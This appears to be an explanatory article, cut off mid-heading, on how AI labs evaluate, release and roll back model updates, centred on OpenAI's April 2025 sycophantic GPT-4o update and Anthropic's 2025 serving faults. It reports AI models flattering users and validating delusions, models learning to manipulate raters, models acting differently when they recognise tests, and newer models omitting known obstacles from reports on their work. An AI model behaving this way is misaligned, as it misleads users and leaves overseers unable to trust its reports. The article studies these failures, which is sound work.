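# How frontier AI labs decide to release, hold back and roll back model updates

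## How a model update is made, checked and shipped

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (roughly a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one partly at random. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on models of this kind, which both companies change many times a year. A *model update* is any change to what users get from a model, including changes that leave the model itself unaltered. An update that improves one thing can cause a *regression*, meaning that the model gets worse at something else it used to do acceptably. If the regression is bad enough, the company may carry out a *rollback*, which returns users to an earlier version or setting.

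Outsiders know this process mainly from the companies' own accounts, and OpenAI and Anthropic wrote some of the most detailed ones after an update went wrong. These accounts are good evidence of which checks a company has, but weaker evidence of how carefully its staff apply them.

In an invented example, users of a company's popular assistant complain that its answers to practical questions are too long. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg gets six paragraphs. A product team proposes an update that makes replies shorter.

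### Four places where behaviour can change

An assistant's behaviour can change in four places, and a change in any of them could shorten its replies.

Retraining a model changes its *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine the probabilities from which it picks each token. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's model for quick replies, to respond better to signs of mental distress, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*.

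The *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the company places before every conversation. The company can edit it without retraining the model. In January 2026, OpenAI edited the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make the model's default personality more conversational.

The *harness* is the product code around the model. It controls how much of the conversation the model receives, which tools it can use and what settings it runs with, including how long it reasons before answering. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the reasoning time for two options in GPT-5.2 Thinking. It also mistakenly shortened a third, Extended, which is meant for questions that need depth and accuracy. OpenAI restored Extended on 4 February, so users who had chosen it got less reasoning time for 25 days, although the option's name had not changed.

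The *serving software* runs the model on the company's chips and sends each request to a machine. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault in August 2025 that sometimes made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A bad configuration on some servers gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, although the model's weights had not changed. A similar fault that favoured the end-of-reply token would make answers shorter, but a product team would not use this method to shorten them deliberately.

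Users see only the reply, and the name in the menu usually stays the same whichever of these has changed. A curt answer may come from retraining, a new instruction, a lower setting or a bug. Answers also vary by chance, so the same question asked twice can get a good answer and then a poor one. In the spring of 2026, many programmers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had got worse. After Anthropic explained what had happened, the software developer Willison (2026) noted that the complaints had a real cause, which lay in the harness rather than the models. He counts a change to the system prompt as part of the harness. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the faults did not affect the API, the direct connection through which developers build their own products on Claude.

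### Post-training and reward signals

A model first learns from a very large body of text, then goes through *post-training*, the later stage that shapes how it behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the post-training steps for ChatGPT. Trainers first adjust the model to imitate ideal replies written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, *reward signals* score them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Separate signals may score whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like answers of that kind.

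The weight given to each signal matters as much as the choice of signals. In an invented example, an accurate but blunt reply scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for user liking, while a less accurate but more pleasing reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. If correctness counts for 80% of the total, the accurate reply scores higher, at 0.80 to 0.74. If it counts for 60%, the pleasing reply scores higher, at 0.78 to 0.70, and training pushes the model towards more replies like it, although nobody intended to make the model less accurate.

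For the shorter-replies update, the team might add a signal that subtracts points for length, which reduces the relative weight of every existing signal. The team would probably also combine this change with others. OpenAI describes testing many small adjustments separately and then combining them into one candidate, so any effect that depends on the combination can first appear in that candidate.

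### The checks, in their usual order

*Offline evaluations* usually come first. Staff run the candidate on a fixed set of prompts and a program scores the replies. OpenAI has sets for mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. It treats the scores as a proxy for how useful the model will be and considers them when making its decision. Suppose the shorter-replies candidate holds steady in mathematics and coding, and its average reply is a third shorter. Those results don't measure whether the replies read as brisk or rude. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 with changes to its tone and conversational flow, it wrote that problems of this kind "don't always show up in benchmarks".

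A *safety evaluation* works in much the same way, but in its prompts a user might, for example, ask for help with a crime or describe suicidal thoughts. Some safety evaluations are *blocking checks*, which a candidate must pass before release. OpenAI says that in spring 2025 these mostly concerned direct harm by a malicious user, while tests for deception and hallucination (the confident invention of facts) served more to track progress than to block a launch. Models that may be at the frontier of capability are also tested on whether they could help someone cause severe harm, for instance with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines the thresholds for these tests. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company is revising the 2025 version of the framework.

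Company staff run these evaluations, and outsiders have begun to examine them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) describes a six-week project in which members of that research group will work at OpenAI and review how well its internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), by two OpenAI researchers, examined how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real use. The natural worry is the opposite, because models often recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and might behave better when they do. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling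 it what the evaluation was for changed the results substantially, in one direction if the description was correct and in the opposite direction if it was wrong. A safety score therefore depends partly on the model's understanding of the test's purpose.

In *red teaming*, company staff and outside testers try to make the candidate misbehave, as an attacker would, and report the prompts and tricks that worked. OpenAI does this for frontier models and for products that carry new kinds of risk, and serious findings can delay a launch. The shorter-replies update would probably not be red teamed. Labs still use red teaming alongside larger automated tests because some harms are too rare to turn up in a sample. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which describes a method of replaying past conversations with a new model, gives the example of a failure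 that occurs once in ten million conversations. A run of a million conversations would have only about a one in ten chance of including it.

In a *spot check*, which OpenAI also calls a "vibe check", experienced staff talk freely with the candidate and judge how it behaves, without fixed prompts or a score. OpenAI values these sessions because they can catch problems that automated tests and user ratings might miss, but admits that they rest partly on taste. In early 2025, testers' impressions could inform a release decision but did not formally block a release. OpenAI promised to change that after it released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April of that year, which flattered and agreed with users at the expense of truth or their interests. In the invented case, three of five testers like the shorter replies. The other two find that the model sounds surer of itself than before, though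 neither can point to a plainly wrong answer.

*Internal use*, or dogfooding, means that employees do their ordinary work with the new version, before the public gets it or alongside them. It yields bug reports and grumbles, along with records of what the model did. It works poorly when staff and customers have different versions, and Anthropic promised in 2026 that more of its employees would use the exact public build of Claude Code. Internal use often only informs, but it can stop a model: OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which staff use exposed faults that earlier tests had missed, and the company paused access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats use by staff as a deployment in its own right, with alignment tests and close monitoring. (Alignment here means how far a model behaves as its developers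 intend.)

In an *A/B test*, the company gives the candidate to a random share of users and leaves everyone else on the current version. Because the split is random, any difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the update. OpenAI's staff compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. The results can carry great weight in the decision. If approval of the shorter replies were two percentage points higher, that would show what users like, but a user who likes a confident answer may have no way of knowing that it is wrong.

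A *canary release* also starts with a small share of traffic, but engineers use it to check whether the update breaks anything. They watch error counts and response times and halt the rollout if these go wrong, so a canary release can block an update. An overconfident reply does not add to the error count, so this check can miss it. Anthropic listed canary releases among its ordinary precautions in 2025. In 2026 it also promised that any change that might make the model less intelligent would go through gradual rollouts and "soak periods", in which a change stays at an early stage for a while before going further.

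*Monitoring after release* can't block an update, but it can lead to a rollback. Automated tools count suspect replies while staff read complaints. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model, meant to improve the length of its replies, less than a week after deploying it. Automated monitoring had detected a rise in content flags, the marks that software puts on possibly unacceptable text. Monitoring has since become a more accepted source of evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) places monitoring during both training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial auditing, a deliberate search for bad behaviour.

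### Major launches and routine updates

An update does not always go through all of these steps, and the public does not always hear about it. A major launch normally comes with a *system card*, a published report on the model's safety tests. For Astra, a 2026 model, OpenAI also published *Path to Astra* in September, which explained why the company judged that the model had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and discussed the safeguards that level requires. The law has also begun to affect such launches. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework that relates its safety practices to new rules for frontier models in California and the European Union.

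A routine update may get a line of release notes. OpenAI's whole entry for GPT-5.3 Instant on 16 March 2026 is one sentence announcing a better follow-up tone and fewer teasers like "You'll never believe…", with no test results. For o3-pro, a version of o3 that thinks for longer, OpenAI referred readers to o3's system card, saying the underlying model was the same. The amount of documentation an update gets depends on its new capabilities and the danger they may bring. It depends little on how many people will notice the change, even though a new tone in a default model reaches everyone who uses it.

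The shorter-replies update would count as routine. When its A/B test ends, its scores are steady, it has passed the safety evaluations, and users rate it slightly higher than the current version. Two of the five testers still think its replies sound too confident, but they have no measurement to support this. The company has to decide whether to release the update despite their concern. OpenAI faced a similar choice over GPT-4o in April 2025 and released the update.

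## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI had launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept changing it under the same name, with five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in the first year. The late April update made the model so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came out the week of the rollback and is short and mostly a list of intentions. Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin" and much preferred the longer account of 2 May, which he compared to a good report on a service outage. Most of what outsiders know about the decision comes from that second account, though the New York Times added a good deal in November 2025 by interviewing employees.

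### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began sending the update to users on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. The company expected the change to be fairly subtle, so it did little to announce the update and put few details in the release notes. But on the Friday, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on X that the update had improved the model's "intelligence and personality", according to the New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

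Users complained at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Thacker (2025) recounts in *Introducing the Glazing Score* ("glazing" is slang for lavish flattery) that ChatGPT also told people they were prophets or gods and exaggerated their IQs. OpenAI said the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and acknowledged that such behaviour can raise safety concerns, including about mental health.

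OpenAI staff spent two days watching early usage, user feedback and internal signals. By Sunday 27 April they could see that the model was not behaving as the company wanted. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday 28 April they began returning users to an earlier version. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. ChatGPT users therefore had the original update from Friday until late Sunday, and some had it with the changed system prompt until about Tuesday.

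### How training made the model more flattering

The update combined several changes, including some that made more use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

One of the changes in the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI had reason to add it, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer the more agreeable reply, a tendency that researchers have since studied in experiments. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

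As the earlier example of a blunt and a pleasing reply showed, a change of weights alone can reverse which reply scores higher. Invented numbers for a flattering reply also show where the order flips. A user shows the model a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main reward counts for 80% of the total and user feedback for 20%, the totals are:

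- honest: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72
- flattering: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66

Training then makes honest replies more likely. If the split is 60% to 40%, the totals become:

- honest: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64
- flattering: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72

Training now makes flattering replies more likely. The order flips once user feedback counts for more than two sevenths (about 29%) of the total.

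A team can test every change separately and still miss the fault. With the same numbers, suppose that two adjustments each move five percentage points of weight from the main reward to user feedback. Either one alone makes the split 75% to 25%, and the honest reply still wins by 0.70 to 0.675. Both together make it 70% to 30%, and the flattering reply wins by 0.69 to 0.68.

OpenAI gave no real indication in either post of how much each change contributed, and the other changes may have worked in different ways. For instance, OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. In *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that memory would at least make flattery more effective, because a model with access to a user's history can tailor its flattery to that user.

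It is also unclear whether OpenAI had trained on user ratings before this update. Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data for the first time, after collecting it for a couple of years. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Mowshowitz, read OpenAI's account the same way and thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky. But in its first post, OpenAI described these ratings as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models. Perhaps OpenAI had already used them in training in some other form and only made them a separate reward signal in April.

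### What the checks had found

OpenAI's list of its checks, published on 2 May, makes it possible to see what each one contributed.

| Check | Could it block a release in April 2025? | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | They informed the decision | Generally good, including the tests of behaviour |
| Safety evaluations | Yes, mostly for direct harm by a malicious user | OpenAI reports no failure |
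| Tests for hallucination and deception | They mostly tracked progress | OpenAI gives no result |
| Severe-risk tests and red teaming | Serious findings could delay a launch, but OpenAI reserved these checks for frontier models and risky new products | OpenAI gives no result |
| Spot checks by expert testers | They informed the decision | Some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off |
| A/B test | It informed the decision | The users who tried the model seemed to like it |
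| Test for sycophancy | The release process had none | – |

The lack of a sycophancy test is odd because OpenAI already knew about the problem. Its Model Spec, the published statement of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were also working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that work was yet part of the release process.

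The testers' warning was vaguer than some retellings suggest. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Some expert testers were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. Since flattery is partly a matter of tone, they may have noticed the sycophancy without naming it. But a manager could not have learned from a comment about tone that the model would encourage users' anger or delusions.

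### The decision to release

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update that had good evaluation and A/B test results solely because of testers' subjective impressions. It released the update because the users who had tried it responded well. On 2 May it wrote that this was "the wrong call".

Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was giving automated evaluations and A/B tests more weight than the spot checks. Mowshowitz wanted to give the testers a veto. He argued that if they collectively think something is off, the company must at least find out why before it launches, and anyone who still wants to launch must persuade them. OpenAI's account doesn't mention that staff could have delayed the update for a few days and read conversations from the A/B test to look for whatever had bothered the testers.

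The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it appeared. OpenAI had used thumbs ratings as part of both the model's training and its evaluation. If people tend to approve of flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and testing with the same kind of ratings makes that look like an improvement. OpenAI conceded that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to show how the model was doing on sycophancy. In its first post, it also said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user may give a compliment a thumbs-up but tire of constant praise within days.

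The case for heeding the testers looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. They were right about this update, but OpenAI did not report in its posts how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out well. If they felt uneasy about half of all candidates, giving them a veto would block many good ones. A contributor to a Columbia University statistics blog raised a similar doubt in *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* (2025). The contributor wrote that experts talking to a model may notice subtle shifts better than benchmarks or crowds of raters do, but that their judgements may be unstable, partly idiosyncratic and a poor guide to how risky an update is. This is a good argument against treating every uneasy feeling as proof of a fault, but a weaker one against a short delay to investigate, which does a company little harm when the update is meant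 to be minor.

### What employees told the New York Times

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. The reporters' account agrees with OpenAI's on the main point, that the company gave good metrics more weight than testers' impressions. It also adds details in several places and does not fit easily with OpenAI's account on two points.

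According to the New York Times, OpenAI chose this version from many candidates that its engineers had made using slightly different recipes. They picked a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety and tried those in A/B tests. One candidate, known inside the company as HH, stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's posts don't say how the update affected usage. By April 2025, the Times reported, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure for the company.

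This suggests that user approval shaped the update twice, first as a reward in training and then as a criterion for choosing which candidate to release. The second step could favour flattery even if OpenAI removed the thumbs signal from training. If candidates differ by chance in how much they flatter, and users like flattery, the most popular candidate will tend to be one of the more flattering ones. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, had called the episode "far from just being a training methodology problem", and the Times's reporting supports him.

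The Times's account of the spot check is more critical than OpenAI's. It reports that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH did too much to prolong conversations and affirmed users in extravagant terms. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says that sycophancy was not explicitly flagged in hands-on testing. Both statements could be true if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but did not list it among the formal findings. The article doesn't date the channel, but mentions it before describing the release. If the employees are right, someone at OpenAI had described the fault fairly exactly while there was still time to act on it.

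The accounts also differ over the version that users got back. OpenAI described it as having "more balanced behavior". The Times identifies it as GG, an update from late March. The rollback removed the most flattering version, but the Times reports that Altman had complained on X that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding.

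Warnings began before HH existed. In March, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases stretched over months and several versions of the model, while HH was in use for only a few days, so they can't show how much harm the April update did. They do show why excessive agreement is a safety concern, and why it mattered which version OpenAI went back to.

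### Whether a ready-made test would have caught the fault

Many critics thought the fault should have been easy to find. Anthropic developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some AI experts were astounded that OpenAI was not using anything similar. Mowshowitz considered sycophancy one of the most likely ways for a model to go wrong and "not that hard to make a test for". Thacker and a friend published a benchmark for it on 30 April, five days after OpenAI finished the rollout.

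A basic test of this kind might send the model a mediocre poem with no comment and ask for a mark out of ten, then send the same poem again with a note that the user is very proud of it. If the mark goes from five to eight, the model is responding to the user's feelings rather than the poem. The test repeats this with a few hundred poems, essays and business plans, and compares the new version's average rise with the current version's. This costs almost nothing compared with training a model.

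Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) that OpenAI "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy", but that the lack of them was only part of the problem. He also asked what such tests would have shown, and whether the version users had by then was any better. He feared that preventing misbehaviour might be much harder than the world can manage today.

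He has good reasons to be cautious. Sycophancy takes several forms. Fortune (2025) lists, among others, agreeing with a user's mistaken belief about health or money, dropping a correct answer when challenged, and giving the same person different answers after small changes in wording. A model could pass the poem test and still do all of these. OpenAI did test behaviour and personality, and the results generally looked good. It is also hard to say how much agreement is too much. A friend who reads your first novel should be kinder than an editor. *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets* suggests that some of the noise in these evaluations is unavoidable because their targets are poorly defined.

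A test also needs a pass mark, and the obvious one would have been the score of the version already in use, which was probably GG. But GG was also too flattering, so HH might have scored only moderately worse, and that difference on one new test might not have outweighed a good A/B result.

Still, these replies don't excuse the lack of any test. OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy, had discussed the risk and had testers who were uneasy about the model's tone. Even a crude score would have given those testers evidence to cite. But a sycophancy test would not have protected the company against the next fault of a different kind. Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI tests for particular problems rather than for worrying behaviour in general, and he and Adler both wanted tests for everything in the Model Spec. OpenAI accepts that it has gaps to fill, but expects that its evaluations "won't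 catch everything".

### What OpenAI promised to change

The two posts contain many promises. On 2 May OpenAI undertook to:

- approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block it;
- block a launch on the strength of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even if the A/B test looks good;
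- give spot checks more weight in the final decision;
- add tests for sycophancy to the release process, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests more generally;
- measure better how well models follow the Model Spec;
- sometimes let volunteers try an update in an "alpha" phase before launch;
- announce even subtle updates, and explain their known limitations.

In the earlier post, OpenAI had also promised to steer the model away from sycophancy by changing its training methods and system prompts, to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and to let people choose among several default personalities.

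The second item in the list matters most because it reverses the reasoning behind the April decision. Mowshowitz recognised it as a form of the veto he wanted, though he was stunned that such concerns could not already block a launch. He was less impressed by the alpha phase. He pointed out that giving a model to volunteers is in many ways already a release, so the company should not do it with a model it would not release generally.

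His main complaint was that OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. Emmett Shear, whom he quotes, explains why this might matter more than any new check. A model that learns to game a reward for solving mathematics problems will produce technically correct answers that don't hold up, but if the reward comes from users' reactions, the model will learn to manipulate users. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction would remove some of the incentive to do this, since people may tire of compliments, but a model that never disagrees can also keep a user satisfied for months.

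Outsiders can check only some of these promises. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by November 2025 customers could choose a personality such as "candid" or "quirky". Despite the promise about known limitations, the one-sentence release note for GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 mentioned none. OpenAI's written rules have changed a good deal since 2025, but nobody outside the company can see how much a tester's unease now counts in a release meeting.

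The commercial pressure that favoured HH also continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told all employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to four employees who spoke to the Times. By then GPT-5, a less validating model, had replaced GPT-4o as the default, and some users found it cold. Turley wrote that the safer version was not connecting with users, and his message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

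### Sycophancy measurements for later models

OpenAI measured sycophancy in GPT-5. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on the benchmark-results site Wizwand, lists figures that appear to come from OpenAI's system card for the model. The score measures how common sycophancy is, so lower is better. GPT-4o scored 14.5. GPT-5's main model scored 5.2, nearly two thirds lower, and its slower reasoning model scored 4.

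A fixed set of prompts can miss sycophancy in ordinary use, but a second set of figures covers it. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* reports that, in early A/B tests, sycophancy with GPT-5's main model was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. This type of A/B test fixes the weakness of the one in April because it estimates how often replies are sycophantic instead of measuring whether people liked them. The offline and online results roughly agree. However, both come from the company that made the model, and the offline baseline is labelled only "GPT-4o", a name that covers many versions, so the scores can't show whether the offline test would have caught HH.

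Independent researchers have mainly studied a related question, how ChatGPT treats people in distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025. They found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

OpenAI's own published tests have moved in the same direction. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), from 27 October, introduced benchmarks for mental health and emotional reliance. The company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update earlier that month, and says the update reduced replies that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65% to 80%. It also examined a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release. About 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT,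 or some 1.2 million people if ChatGPT has the 800 million weekly users the Times reports. Such a small share of users would hardly affect the average result of an A/B test.

Emotional reliance and sycophancy overlap but are different faults. A model can praise a terrible business plan without making anyone dependent on it. The more recent system cards include scores for emotional reliance but have no separate section on sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the default models that ChatGPT received on 6 August, has sections on disallowed content, mental health, hallucinations and severe risks. In its mental health tests, a simulated user talks with the model at length and tries to provoke bad replies. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies.

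| Test (higher is better) | GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.991 | 0.981 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.989 | 0.961 |
| Self-harm | 0.967 | 0.901 |

OpenAI considered the two models largely comparable, apart from a statistically significant regression on self-harm. In deliberately difficult tests on that subject, the share of messages that broke its policies rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI released the model despite this because it had seen no increase in undesirable replies on any of the three subjects when it tried the model with real users. It promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

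As in April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to a good result with real users than to a warning from another check. But this time it used the online test to look for bad replies as well as satisfied users, and it published the unfavourable result on the day of the release. The card gives no figures for the online result, so the public still has to take it on trust.

OpenAI's larger 2026 launches follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol in mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. It also covers hallucination and deception, two of the four faults that OpenAI had promised to treat as reasons to block a launch. One deception test disables a search tool that the model needs for its task and checks whether the model admits that it couldn't search. None of the card's headings on safety and alignment mentions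 sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card for an October update, has a section on another test, MentalHealthBench. OpenAI may well run sycophancy tests without publishing the scores, since it promised to make the tests part of its release process but didn't promise to report the results each time.

The newest card is OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, dated 17 November 2026. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the seven safety findings at the top of the card. One is a regression in honesty. The new models are more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they report on their work. The other six concern cybersecurity, AI self-improvement, resistance to misuse, evaluation awareness, monitoring of the model's reasoning, and protection against unauthorised copying of its abilities.

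## Two periods of declining quality at Anthropic, 2025 and 2026

The expert testers who felt uneasy about GPT-4o had noticed something that OpenAI's automated tests missed, but Anthropic's experience suggests that people aren't always better at finding such faults. Claude got worse for many users in August and September 2025 and again in March and April 2026, and Anthropic published a detailed report each time. Customers noticed the decline first. Anthropic's evaluations had missed most of the faults, and so had the employees who made spot checks or used Claude in their own work.

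The two reports describe six faults, none of which involved a change to a model's weights. The 2025 faults were in the serving software, and the 2026 faults were in Claude Code's harness and system prompt. Nearly all the technical detail comes from Anthropic. The April 2026 report appears to be the company's latest such report.

### Three faults in the serving software, 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers reach it directly or through two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. The company aims for the same quality everywhere, but in August 2025 three faults overlapped. Anthropic gives these dates for its own services:

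| Fault | Models | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September, when the fix began to roll out |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25 to 28 August |
| | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| Compiler fault | Haiku 3.5 | 25 or 26 August to 4 September |
| | Opus 3 (probably) and Sonnet 4 (possibly) | Opus 3 until 12 September |

The misrouting sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a much larger *context window* of a million tokens. The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to those servers, where they got worse answers for reasons Anthropic doesn't explain. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across machines, and accidentally sent many more short requests to the wrong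 servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted.

About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Even a low rate per message can affect that many people. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 50 messages would have a one in three chance of at least one going to the wrong server. The chances weren't independent, because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there, so some people got a long run of poor answers while others saw nothing wrong. Misrouting was much rarer for customers of the cloud services, peaking at 0.18% on Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

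A bad configuration on the TPU servers caused the corrupted output, which included obvious syntax errors in code as well as the stray Thai and Chinese characters described earlier. Anthropic's first public notice, which Willison quoted on 30 August in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, covered only part of this problem. In it, Anthropic attributed 56.5 hours of worse answers from Opus 4.1 to a rollout of serving software that it had since reversed. The dates match those of the corrupted output, but by Anthropic's later account the same fault continued to corrupt some Sonnet 4 replies until 2 September, after the notice appeared.

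The compiler fault was in the program that translates engineers' code into instructions for a chip. If a user asks for the capital of France, the model might give "Paris" a probability of 92% and divide the rest among thousands of other tokens. The serving software then discards the least likely tokens and picks at random among those that remain. Claude is too large for one chip, so many chips share the calculation and must compare their results to find the most likely tokens.

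In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers found that this comparison occasionally lost the most probable token. Some steps used 16-bit numbers, while the compiler had switched others to more precise 32-bit numbers to save time. In a simplified illustration, one step rounds the top score, which belongs to "Paris", from 0.918 up to 0.92 and uses that as the minimum. Another step compares the exact 0.918 with this minimum and discards "Paris". The engineers added a workaround.

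In late August 2025 Anthropic rewrote this code and removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the underlying problem. But the workaround had also been hiding another fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. This method should have made mistakes only among very unlikely tokens, but sometimes it returned completely wrong results, and "Paris" could disappear again. This happened only with certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. Even turning on debugging tools could change the result, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time. Anthropic rolled back the change and switched to an exact method, which it found no longer slowed the software much.

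### Why the checks missed the 2025 faults

Anthropic tested changes to its serving software with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and canary releases, but admits that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting".

Tests can miss a decline in quality partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A model that names Lyon as the capital of France may correct itself in the next sentence, and a coding model that makes a syntax error can read the error message and fix the line. A test that scores only the final result counts both as successes, but the user still sees a muddled answer or waits longer for a working program.

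The evaluation scores also varied by chance from one run to the next. Even if every misrouted reply had been wrong, the routing error would at first have lowered an average score by at most 0.8 percentage points, a drop that is easy to mistake for chance.

Users' complaints were also hard to interpret, because each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms. Reports began in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

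Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users have not sent in as feedback. This is reasonable, since people show Claude their company's code and their medical worries. But it meant that the engineers often had average scores without the conversations behind them. Anyone reading a conversation would notice a Thai word in the middle of an English answer, but such an error barely changes an average score.

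Anthropic says specific examples from users helped it isolate the faults. The examples were more useful than the thumbs ratings in the GPT-4o case because they described particular failures that engineers could look for.

Anthropic acknowledged the problems in stages. *Model output quality* (2025), the incident log on its status page, first described the misrouting on 9 September, five weeks after it began. At the time, the company said the fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests, with a greater impact from 29 August. It did not give the figure for the worst hour, 16%, until its full report of 17 September.

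### A lower default for reasoning, March 2026

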